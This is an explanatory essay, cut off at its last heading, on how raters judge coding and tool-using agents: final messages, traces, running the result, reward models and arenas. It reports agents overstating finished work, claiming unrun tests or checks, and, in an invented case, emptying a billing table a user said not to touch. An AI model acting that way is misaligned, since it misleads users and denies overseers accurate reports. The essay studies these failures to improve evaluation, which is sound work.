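# Whether raters of coding and tool-using agents run and inspect the work

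## What a rater can look at when an agent has finished a task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps. The companies that build agents pay people, called raters, to judge the results. They use these judgments in training, so later versions of an agent tend to do more of whatever raters reward.

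A chatbot's reply is the whole product, so a rater may need to look up a fact, but everything she is judging is on the screen. An agent's product is the end state, which means the files, databases and settings as the agent left them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) defines the result of a coding agent's run as the final state of its environment. The agent usually closes with a final message to the user, which is only a report of the work. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may say in its final message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

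### Three levels of inspection

The shallowest check is to read only the agent's final message. A rater can also read the trace, which is the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs (what its commands and searches returned). Or she can inspect the end state by opening the spreadsheet, loading the web page or running the program. Raters usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where untrusted code can do no harm.

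Some rating interfaces let raters inspect an agent's files as well as its finished result, though raters may not open them. Arena, which runs public votes on AI systems, logs every file an agent creates or edits in its Code Arena, and voters can browse the source files and try a live preview before they choose. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had users compare complete data analyses, each with its report, source code, generated files and execution log.

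A rater can read the final message in a minute and learn whether the agent understood the request, whether it can explain itself, and whether it admits to gaps. Admissions of gaps seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the records of their sessions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

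A rater cannot tell from the message alone whether the success it reports is real. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. The sessions came from developers on public repositories who had opted into logging, so the rate may not carry over to other settings. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, outright invention was uncommon, but 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests.

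The trace shows a rater what the agent did and what it skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in whole. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unopened files. A rater would need a list of the files the agent opened to detect this, because neither the agent's message nor the finished review document would reveal it.

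Traces are tedious to read, though. In the personal-assistant tasks collected in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), the median run had 53 recorded events and 20 tool calls. The form of the record matters too. Results from a small study of 20 participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) suggest that people understand a run and locate its errors better from a visual layout than from a coding tool's native log.

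A more serious limit is that the trace contains only the checks the agent ran. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, replayed ten agents' runs up to the first complete solution, scored that solution with the task's official evaluator, and compared the score with the results of the agent's own checks. The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. When the checks exposed no error, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.

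That last number depends on how hard the tasks are. The agents' checks passed nearly four in ten wrong solutions and about nine in ten right ones. If the same checks were used on easier tasks, where 80% of first attempts are right, a solution that passed would be correct roughly 90% of the time. But someone reading a single trace doesn't know whether the task is easy or hard.

Running the result can answer questions that never came up during the session. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin, started it successfully with a mock client (a stand-in for the real program) in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. When the user tried it, the plugin hung. The trace did contain a passing test, but that test didn't check what the user wanted.

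Inspecting the end state also has limits. A rater finds only the faults she happens to trigger, and she can't see how the agent reached the result. The Qwen Team (2026) points out in *The Verification Horizon* that a check on the final files cannot distinguish a legitimate fix from one the agent copied out of the original project's later history. Some work, such as a market analysis or a memo, can only be read, so its appearance can again influence the rater. Sun and colleagues compared human votes with those of three language-model judges making the same choice. People picked the analysis with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often.

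### A date parser, inspected three ways

In an invented example, an invoicing program reads dates from documents. It correctly reads 2026-12-05 as 5 December, but it crashes on 31/12/2026 because it takes the first number for the month. The user asks an agent to fix the crash. The project has four test files. The agent changes one setting so that the parser expects the day to come before the month, then reports, "Fixed. Day-first dates now parse correctly. All tests pass."

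A rater who reads only this message sees a relevant, clear answer with no warning signs. If she is careful, she gives it perhaps four out of five and marks her confidence as low, since she has confirmed nothing. Many rating forms would have no place to record low confidence, so her four would look the same as one from a rater who had checked the work.

She then opens the trace and sees that the agent listed the test folder and got back the names of all four files. It ran one of them, the file for dates with slashes, and its 14 tests passed. It ran nothing else before its final message. "All tests pass" is therefore unsupported, although the other three files might pass too. A careful rater would give this a two or three, because the fix probably cures the crash but the agent claimed more than it knew. A skilled programmer who studies the edit, which is also in the trace, may suspect that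 the new setting affects other date formats, but reading the edit would not confirm it.

Then she runs the program. It handles 31/12/2026 correctly, but when she tries a date in the old format, 2026-12-05, she gets 12 May. The program doesn't crash or show an error message, so it will put wrong dates on invoices from now on without warning. One of the test files that the agent skipped covers this format, and it fails. The careful rating is now one out of five, because the agent's fix for a visible fault introduced another that the user can't see.

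If the rater had tried only the date from the original complaint, she would have seen it work and might have given a five, a less accurate score than she would have given after reading the trace. If she had run everything but never opened the trace, she would have known that the claim about the tests was false, but not why. An agent that skips three test files has a different fault from one that runs them, sees a failure and hides it, and feedback about honest reporting ought to treat the two differently.

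Real agents are often more diligent than this one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and checked whether two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before the final message. Both did so in all 288 steps. The paper still confirmed 13 over-claims across the agents. The real case most like the date parser is probably one in *AgentSWE*, where GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of a program file that differed from every version it had run.

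### From a rating to a trained agent

Developers more commonly train on preference comparisons than on scores out of five. In a comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that the interface may offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but that developers have often reduced the answer to a choice between the two. He also stresses that the chosen output is better only relative to the other, which means both may be wrong.

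Raters can give the same pair of agents opposite labels depending on whether they look at the messages, the traces or the programs. Suppose the agent above, A, is compared with agent B, which fixes the date parser's crash without disturbing the other formats and writes: "Day-first dates now parse. I ran one of the four test files and have not run the rest." Many raters would choose A from the messages because its work looks more finished. The traces favor B, because both agents ran one file and only B admitted it. B's program is also clearly better, because it leaves the other formats intact.

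Developers turn such labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every output a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

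The scores come from a reward model, a language model that developers have altered to output a single number for a request and a response. As Lambert explains, they train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Suppose the rater chose A. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the loss on this pair is 0.69. The loss is 0.31 if the model already scores A higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores A lower by 1. Each training step raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected one's, with larger changes the more the model's prediction disagreed with the rater. The formula doesn't take into account how the rater reached her choice, so a label from someone who ran both programs counts the same as a label from someone who skimmed two messages.

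Once fitted, the reward model replaces the rater while the agent is trained by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, the reward model scores each attempt, and the agent is updated to make the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This repeats over many tasks, and no person needs to look at the attempts.

Developers train coding agents on automatic tests and the verdicts of judges as well as on human ratings. Tests can catch mistakes that a hurried person might miss. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the reward drops to zero if the agent breaks any existing behaviour that the tests cover, which would have caught the swapped date. But tests don't measure everything that matters. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) notes that two programs can pass the same tests and still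 differ in quality and in their value to developers. Companies mostly don't disclose how much weight they give to people's ratings or what they instruct raters to open. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process.

### Who should inspect the work

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BIGCODEARENA* that people can't reliably judge code by reading it, and they built a voting site that runs the two programs being compared and lets the voter try them out.

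A different view is that the trace is enough. It holds the commands and their results, a rater can read it without a working copy of the software, and it shows misconduct that isn't visible in a working program. Smyth and colleagues used only the trace to measure which files an agent opened. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) adds that success or failure doesn't explain the process behind a run, but says that its own analysis of traces doesn't explain exactly why a given run failed.

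Others would have programs inspect the work. Sanayei and colleagues built a verifier, a program that scores an agent's work, which searches both the trace and the end state and accepts a claim only after checking it against its source. *StateAct* (2026) goes further in one respect by giving its checking program the task and access to the machine but never the agent's account of what it did, so a persuasive account can't affect the result.

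Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how often raters run the work when nothing forces them to. If they mostly do already, there is little left to argue about. The second is how many errors they catch when they can run it. If they catch few, sandboxes and extra hours help little, and the case for programs is stronger. The third is what a reward model learns from raters who saw only part of the work. Their mistakes might average out over thousands of comparisons, in which case a quick reading would be enough, or they might consistently favor the agent that sounds as if it has finished.

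## The case for having raters run the code

One reason to have raters run code is that code is hard to read. To predict what a program will do, a rater has to work through it line by line and track every value that changes. Zhuo and colleagues call this mentally exhausting and add that it often takes specific expertise. They also point out that code written by language models often looks correct but fails when it runs, or runs smoothly but does something the user didn't ask for. In their example, two models are asked for a gallery website. Both models' code looks reasonable as text, and a voter would struggle to choose between them, but when the sites are running, one shows an attractive, working grid of pictures and the other doesn't.

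On this view, raters should run the code because they can then observe how it behaves instead of predicting it from reading. Running the code also lets more people serve as raters, since someone who has never written JavaScript can still notice that a button does nothing.

### Running a program in one's head

Zhuo and colleagues write that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they haven't run it, and they cite three studies of programmers. All three are relevant, but none tested exactly that claim.

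In the oldest study, Détienne and Soloway's *An empirically-derived control structure for the process of program understanding* (1990), expert programmers filled in blanks in programs while talking aloud. Normally they simulated the code in general terms. When the code clashed with their expectations or gave them too little information, they turned to other strategies, including working through it with concrete values. This supports the idea that people understand code partly by simulating it, but the study aimed to identify strategies, not to count mistakes.

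Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exam papers of 38 students who had just finished a first semester of Java. The students averaged 77% when working out by hand what a few simple statements would produce, 48% with loops, and 32% on a loop with a condition inside it. Beginners are clearly unreliable at simulating code by hand. But predicting a program's output is a different task from deciding whether the program does what a customer wanted. The researchers mainly studied whether students who trace code well also write it well, and found that the two skills are correlated.

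The third study, Hassan, Zeng and Zilles (2024), *Evaluating How Novices Utilize Debuggers and Code Execution to Understand Code*, is a randomised trial in which 421 students on an introductory Python course were asked to explain a short function in plain English. Some could run the function on inputs of their choice. The others had a debugger, which steps through a program one line at a time and shows each value as it changes. Those who could run the function got 44.9% right, compared with 30.1% for those with the debugger. No group relied on reading alone, so the trial compares two ways of running code. Hassan and colleagues mention earlier research in which novices understood more complex programs with such tools than by reading, which would have been a better citation for the claim.

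In the trial, students with plain execution tried 3.63 inputs on average and those with the debugger tried 2.55, and the paper suggests that trying more inputs may have helped. The advantage of plain execution shrank as the functions grew more complicated, and in the study's fitted model the two tools are equally helpful for a function with about five distinct paths through it. An agent's work on a real project can easily have many more paths than that, so a rater who sees only the finished output may also need to look inside the program.

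*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) gives more direct evidence that mental simulation is hard. In one experiment, 15 people who knew basic Python saw ten lines such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to recall the values. They remembered about seven on average. Across the experiments, people also swapped values between variables by mistake. Unlike raters, the participants couldn't take notes. But in this experiment they only had to remember values, while a rater also has to do the arithmetic and follow the program from one file to another.

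A proper test of the argument would have two groups judge the same programs, with only one group seeing them run. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) comes fairly close. Some participants checked an AI assistant's code in an editor that displayed the program's values as it ran, and others worked without this display. In six cases, someone failed to check the code successfully, and all six were in the group without the display. Some of these people trusted the assistant's code too much and others too little. Six failures is a small number, and the study varied how much effort it took to see the program's behavior, not whether people were allowed to run it. Still, the result suggests that letting people run the code may not be enough if doing so is tedious.

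Even with better tools, running code can expose a mistake only if the mistake changes the output for the input being tried. Hassan and Zilles (2022), in *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*, watched students use these tools to correct their own misreadings of code. Some students had misunderstood a program but still arrived at the right answer for the input at hand, and none of those students found their mistake. Similarly, running a faulty program won't reveal the bug to a rater who tries only inputs that the program handles correctly.

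### From a model's reply to a running program

A rating sandbox has to turn a model's written reply into something a voter can click on. BigCodeArena, the voting site that Zhuo and colleagues built, is a convenient example because they published its design.

A voter types a request and two anonymous models answer it. Models normally label each block of code with its language, and the site uses these labels to extract the program and decide where to run it. The site supports ten languages and eight environments. For example, one environment serves ordinary web pages, another runs games written in Python, and a plain interpreter handles scripts that only print text or draw a chart.

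The program probably relies on libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote. The site reads the program's import lines and installs any missing libraries. It keeps 101 of the most popular Python packages ready to save time. If the sandbox fails to install something a good program needs, the program will crash and the voter may unfairly blame the model.

Next, the site places the code in a ready-made project, builds it, and runs it in a fresh container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. Each program gets its own container, so neither can interfere with the other or with the voting site. Time and memory limits stop a program stuck in an endless loop.

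For a script, the voter sees the printed output, any charts and any error messages. For a web page or a game, she sees a live copy inside the voting page, where she can click, type, scroll and resize the window. She can also edit the code and run it again, for example to check whether a calculator handles negative numbers.

The site shows the two results together, after both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running. Otherwise voters might favor whichever appeared first, and the vote would partly measure speed. Voters pick A, B, a tie or "both bad" before learning which models they were comparing.

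All this works because the programs are small. BigCodeArena instructs the models to put everything in one file, to avoid web addresses that need an access key, and to write command-line programs that finish quickly and never wait for the user to type. These rules make sense for a public website, but they exclude most of what a professional programmer works on.

### Sandboxes for whole agents

An agent usually starts from an existing project and changes it, so comparing two agents takes more setup. For the invoicing program with the faulty date parser, the platform would first take a snapshot of the project, including its files, library versions and test database. Each agent would then get a separate copy. If they shared one, the second agent would start from the first agent's edits, and the rater couldn't tell whose fix she was testing. When the agents stopped, the platform would save both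 end states so that the rater could open what each agent left.

A rater's testing also changes the copy being tested. Suppose one agent's version crashes when it creates the first invoice in an empty database, but leaves a half-finished record behind. The second attempt then works, so the next rater to open the same copy won't see the crash. The platform therefore has to restore the saved end state before each new rater begins, and preferably whenever a rater asks.

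Some public platforms already do part of this. *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes the launch of Code Arena by LMArena, now called Arena. Agents on Code Arena build web apps in isolated environments, and the platform logs their commands and edits, stores snapshots, and lets users return to saved sessions.

Other parts of the real world are hard to copy. An invoicing program may use a bank's payment service, and nobody will let hundreds of raters send real payments. Developers usually substitute a mock, but a mock returns only the responses its author thought of. The plugin described earlier, for example, started perfectly with a mock client but hung for the user. Test accounts have a similar weakness, since they rarely have the odd permissions and long, untidy history of real accounts.

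A rater with ten minutes will also miss faults that appear only with time or large amounts of data, such as a slow memory leak that makes a program fail after a week, or a program that becomes very slow when a table reaches a million rows. Engineers can simulate some of these conditions by moving the sandbox's clock forward or filling its database with fake customer records, but someone has to set this up for each project and guess in advance what might go wrong.

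Platforms have started to close part of the gap by letting users bring their own projects. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since August 2026 users have been able to connect the agents on its site to their own GitHub repositories, where the agents can propose changes. This makes the user's real code available, but the bank and the customers are still missing. The same update added a panel that displays the edited lines, which helps users read the changes rather than run them.

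### The votes on BigCodeArena

Zhuo and colleagues ran BigCodeArena for five months in 2025 and collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. The ten models included OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most users came from open-source communities and received free access to the models instead of pay. Another 15 volunteers with programming experience followed detailed guidelines.

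The researchers removed comparisons with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes for the ranking. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order changed little when the researchers compared only programs that had run in the same environment.

The drop may include people who ran the code, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of the voters never did. The filter combined two conditions, and a person who ran both programs but left after one exchange would fail it. The remaining conversations also had to contain a vote, and people often try out a chatbot without voting. In other conversations there may have been nothing to run, because the user wanted an explanation.

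A record of execution shows only that a program ran, so the 4,731 votes do not prove that each voter studied the results. The site's logs of clicks and keystrokes are a better guide to attention, but they cover only web pages, games and other interactive apps. They leave out the plain interpreter, which was used in nearly 6,000 conversations and gives voters little to click on.

To check the quality of the votes, Zhuo and colleagues had two experienced programmers judge 470 of the comparisons again without seeing the original votes. The programmers had to run every program, interact with it and decide within ten minutes. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the experts agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the volunteers weren't careless, but it doesn't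 show whether running the code improves judgment, because the experts ran it too and any bias that comes from looking at a finished product could affect both groups.

### Language-model judges with and without the results

The researchers also turned the votes into a benchmark called BigCodeReward, which tests how often a language model acting as a judge between two outputs makes the same choice as the human voter. Each judge chose A, B or a tie, first from the conversation and code alone, then with the results of running the code too. These results could include printed text, error messages and screenshots. For five of the 15 judges, the table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human vote.

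| Judge | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved. The two that got worse were both versions of InternVL3, an open model that accepts images. Zhuo and colleagues attribute such drops to models not handling mixed text and images robustly, so a judge may use evidence badly even when it receives the right evidence.

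Zhuo and colleagues say that the overall improvement reinforces their reason for building the site, but it does so less than it seems to, because the voters had seen the programs run. Suppose, as an extreme case, that they had all voted for the page with the nicer colors. A judge with only the code would have trouble predicting their choices, while a judge with a screenshot could see the colors too, so its agreement with the voters would go up regardless of correctness. Agreement would also go up if the voters had instead chosen the program with fewer bugs, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two cases.

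The result does show that the votes depended on things the judges couldn't easily work out from the code. People who only read the code would probably miss some of those things too, so their votes would differ. The votes of people who ran the programs are presumably better, because a crash on the screen is hard to overlook. To confirm this, researchers would need a standard independent of both groups. For example, they could run thorough hidden tests on every program, ask one group to vote after reading the code and another after running it, and see whose choices match the test results more often.

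BigCodeArena's ranking of models can be roughly compared with that of Chatbot Arena, the older site on which it is based, which shows voters the two replies without running them. The rank correlation between BigCodeArena and Chatbot Arena's coding votes was 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical order. The difference is not necessarily the effect of running the code, because BigCodeArena's correlation with WebDev Arena, which also ran the programs, was only 0.50. Counting only BigCodeArena's votes on ordinary web pages raised that correlation to 0.68. The differences between the sites' rankings probably owe a lot to who voted and what they asked for.

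### Arenas for agents

The newer arenas are closer to real agent work, and some are much larger. Arena had counted 125,171 votes on 37 models in Code Arena by 1 February 2026. SWE-Agent-Arena compares coding agents that work from the command line, and anyone can submit an agent. *Computer Agent Arena* (2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, often across several applications. Its votes ranked the agents very differently from fixed benchmarks. They also revealed errors that those benchmarks don't assess, such as losing track of information during long tasks.

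That reversal supports letting people set the tasks and watch the outcome. It doesn't prove that the voters were right and the benchmarks wrong, because the two also used different tasks, and some of the voters' requests were ambiguous or open-ended.

A different approach is to have people judge code where they already work. AIhub's *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an extension for a popular code editor that offers developers two completions of the code they are writing and records which one they choose. The extension had logged more than 25,000 choices. Developers have their whole project in front of them, which no public sandbox can offer. But they have to accept or reject a fragment in the middle of their work, and the choice alone doesn't show whether they ran it.

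Arena has since dropped paired votes for its ranking of general-purpose agents. In Agent Arena, each user works with one agent on her own task, and the platform randomly assigns the underlying model so that it can compare models across many sessions. According to Arena, the first version's score combined the user's clicks on "approve" or "disapprove", her praise and complaints, and whether she accepted the agent's corrections. It also included how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. Arena updated these signals in November 2026.

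The scale is impressive, at 160,480 tasks in a single week, and a user who needs the result has a good reason to try it. But an approval click doesn't record whether she did. Arena reports that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who approves such a result without opening it gives the agent credit for work it never did. In October 2026 Arena published an index of agents' behavior, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, and found that even the leading ones still sometimes claimed checks they had never performed.

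### The pull of what is visible

The most serious objection to having raters run the code is that it draws their attention to what appears on the screen. Two sign-up pages can behave identically even if one stores passwords safely and the other keeps them as plain text that any intruder could read. If the unsafe page has nicer buttons, raters will probably prefer it. Maintainability is just as hard to see. A program that repeats the same block of code in twelve places may run perfectly today, but anyone who later needs to change that block will have to change all twelve copies.

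Public arenas lean towards qualities that voters can see. LMArena's announcement lists functionality, usability, fidelity to the request and "design, taste, and aesthetics" among the things voters assess, but doesn't mention security. On BigCodeArena, about 63% of the requests were for web pages, games, diagrams or creative projects. In one session that Zhuo and colleagues describe, a user asked for an event planner and checked that the form accepted a date, a time and a link. The user then called the page "very boring looking" and asked for emojis and brighter colors. Voters on the site could also give optional, separate ratings for correctness, efficiency, maintainability and design.

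The voters also spent little time with the running programs. Of 5,557 recorded sessions, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In half a minute, a voter can see that a page loads and looks good, but can hardly find out whether one customer can open another customer's invoices.

*Computer Agent Arena*, by contrast, found that people's preferences depended mainly on whether the agent had done the task correctly, and less on whether it interacted well with the user or corrected its own mistakes. But many of its computer tasks have a more definite right answer than a request for an attractive website.

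The BigCodeReward results also suggest that running code helps with more than judging appearance. Among the 13 judges that improved, seeing the results of running the code raised agreement with voters by an average of about 7 percentage points on scientific computing and on problem solving, where the output is often just text or numbers. The average gain was about 14 points on diagrams, where appearance is nearly all that matters, but only about 3 on web pages. The gain on web pages may be small because the judges saw only the first screenshot, while the voters could click around.

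Neat formatting, helpful comments and a confident explanation can also make bad code look good to a rater who only reads it, and BigCodeArena's instructions require the models to explain their solution. A rater who runs a program can still read it, and some security faults are easier to find by trying to exploit them. For instance, she could change the invoice number in the browser's address bar and see whether someone else's invoice appears. She has to know to try this, though, and casual voters usually don't.

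The objection is therefore strong against a single vote after a quick look, but much weaker against running code in general. A company that cares about security and maintainability can ask for separate scores on them and pay a specialist to read the code as well as run it. That makes each rating slower and more expensive, and public arenas that depend on volunteers can't easily demand it. Their votes also affect more than the rankings. Since July 2026, Arena has offered automatic evaluations that use reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. If those users overlooked unsafe code because the page looked good, the reward models will tend not to penalize it.

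## The case for rating from the record of the session

Raters sometimes can't rerun an agent's work. They can't rebook a flight to check whether the original booking went through, and they may not have access to the customer data a program needs. The trace is usually still available because the platform saved it during the session.

Even when the software runs, the rater needs a way to tell whether the results are right, and many projects have no suitable tests. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 64,689 coding tasks from 358 public Python projects. They set up working environments for only 11 of those projects, which yielded 2,438 tasks with tests they could run. Existing tests can also mislead raters. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out that tests from real projects are often too specific and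 sometimes unrelated to the problem the agent had to fix.

A test result also says nothing about degree. Suppose an agent tries to fix the date parser eight times and fails every time. In one attempt it finds the right setting but mistypes the value, and in another it edits an unrelated file. The tests give both attempts a zero. This matters in training because common methods of reinforcement learning compare attempts at the same task with one another. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, give the formula for one such method, GRPO, which (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) is:

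advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions in an attempt. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from eight expensive runs. Someone who read the traces could still rank the attempts.

Successful attempts also differ in efficiency. For *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, raters compared two successful traces of the same task and chose the more efficient one. But a formula that compares the number of tool calls and messages with human reference counts for the task matched about 79% of a separate set of these choices, so a program could probably do much of this work.

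An agent's conduct is harder to judge without the trace. For example, a user might tell the agent not to touch the billing database, but the agent empties one of its tables to get a clean test, then restores the table from a backup. The end state is the same as if the agent had obeyed, so only the trace reveals the violation. If the agent had not restored the table, a rater could find the deletion by comparing the database before and after, but she would have to think to look there, whereas the trace would show it as a single command.

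*PADMÉ* (2026) shows how a rating form can separate conduct from success. Raters compare two agent conversations on one named criterion only. They can open the tool results and the policy the agent had to follow, and they are told that a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one on the criterion. They also record whether they are certain, leaning one way or guessing, so that guesses can be distinguished from confident judgments in the data.

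### What reading costs

*PADMÉ*'s instructions suggest spending about a minute on each example and add that "it might hurt to think too much". Setting up software takes longer. Pan and colleagues, for example, spent about 200 hours of their own time and 10,000 processor hours on their environments.

The comparison favors reading less than it appears to, though. Two hundred hours is about five minutes for each of the 2,438 tasks, and an environment, once built, can be reused for any number of attempts, while someone has to read every new trace. Projects that are harder to set up would take longer, and Pan and colleagues left out 347 of their 358 projects.

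Traces have also grown long. Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5% of the traces they wanted to score fit within 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In ordinary English prose, 32,000 tokens would be more than 20,000 words. A rater who has a minute to read that much will skim, and the agent's own commentary is the easiest part to skim.

A program can read session records much faster than a person can. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) describes a program that scores the structure of coding traces, and estimates that the program could process 258,134 traces in about 3.1 processor hours. A person who spent a minute on each trace would need about 4,300 hours.

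### Rating one message at a time

Raters can make a long trace manageable by rating it as it grows. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how raters did this while teaching the model to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks which month was best. The model writes two possible next messages, one with code that adds up the sales for each month and one with code that finds the largest single sale. The rater picks the first. The system runs that code and adds its output, a table of monthly totals, to the conversation. The model then writes two more messages, each interpreting the table, and the rater chooses again. If both messages have major problems, she edits one and the session continues from her version. She can't rank or edit the tool outputs.

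In step-by-step rating, the rater compares two messages that follow the same history, so she has only one decision to judge. Two complete traces may differ from the first command onward, and developers then can't tell from a preference for one trace which of its steps was the good one. Step-by-step rating also lets the rater use real tool outputs without setting anything up herself.

A rater who works during the session judges each command before seeing what it returns, and she never finds out where a rejected message would have led. She may reject a clumsy search that would have found the answer. Her corrections also keep the session on course, so the agent gets less practice recovering from its own mistakes. Meta partly made up for this by collecting sessions in which a tool call didn't give a satisfying answer.

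Meta's raters began with single uses of a tool and later moved on to multi-step tasks and data analysis, which were still much smaller jobs than changing a large software project. For long documents and code repositories, the same report calls human annotation "largely impractical" because reading so much text is tedious and slow, and Meta relied mainly on synthetic data instead. Meta's account therefore supports having people read fairly short sessions, but not the long ones that coding agents now produce.

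Other laboratories have published little as specific. The closest later description is probably in *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Raters saw one proposed step at a time and marked the agent's thought, choice of tool and tool input each as correct or incorrect. They rewrote whatever was wrong, and the agent continued from the corrected step. This produced 1,731 step labels across 485 tasks.

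Nath and colleagues also compared reward models trained on step labels with ones trained only on whether the final answer was right. The step-trained models were better at picking a correct attempt out of several, by 19% on attempts from a base model and 11% on attempts from a fine-tuned one. The result favors judging steps over judging only answers, but a language model wrote the labels for this experiment, so it doesn't show how well human readers judge steps.

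Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, divide the work into even smaller pieces. Several raters mark each line of a program as correct or wrong. Each rater has an estimated reliability p, which rises or falls with her answers to questions whose correct answers are already known. For each line, the system adds log(p / (1 − p)) for every rater who marked it correct and subtracts it for every rater who marked it wrong. The logistic function then converts the total into the probability that the line is correct. If two raters with a reliability of 0.8 approve a line and one with 0.6 rejects it, that probability is 0.91.

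This is a sensible way to combine the judgments of raters who make independent mistakes. It doesn't help when they all misread the same line, and the share of correct lines is a poor measure of a program. In one of the paper's examples, a six-line function for finding the highest common factor of two numbers has two wrong lines. It returns 0 for nearly every input, but it would score 0.67 because four of its six lines are correct.

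Agreement between step raters can be high when the question is narrow. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people decided whether an agent should answer directly or call a tool for fresh information. Their agreement was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even so, the researchers set aside 2,576 of the 5,592 samples because the average rating was too uncertain. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025) asked people a looser question, which of several next steps they "would use", and gave no further criteria. It used their choices to check an automatic verifier, but a rater's intuition is a weak standard for that if she doesn't know where the step leads.

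Step ratings can also reflect how an agent presents its work. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) let people vote on the intermediate steps and finished reports of three research agents. GPT Researcher had the best reports but received the lowest share of upvotes for its steps. The paper attributes this to the agent running several processes in parallel and showing users only short, abstract and loosely ordered messages. The voters may have been right that the steps were uninformative, but a reward model trained on such votes would give higher scores to agents that describe their work well.

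*SWE-Trail* (2026) deals with the unseen consequences of a step by replacing the rater with a program. The program first ranks several possible next actions from the same point. It then compares two branches that the agent has executed from that point, and must declare a tie unless one shows more progress. Human raters could do the same, but they would have to read two continuations for each choice.

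Some newer reports describe training without step raters. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding rewards that come from running tests, and tool-use rewards that come from valid calls, the state of the database and a judge's opinion of the final state. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team took feedback from senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant during their normal work. A program stripped out the assistant's reasoning and any long tool outputs, then a judge read each exchange and inferred from the engineer's reply how well the assistant had done. An engineer who writes "that broke the login page" has evidently run something, but a reply like "thanks, next" may come from someone who hasn't.

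### Matters of taste

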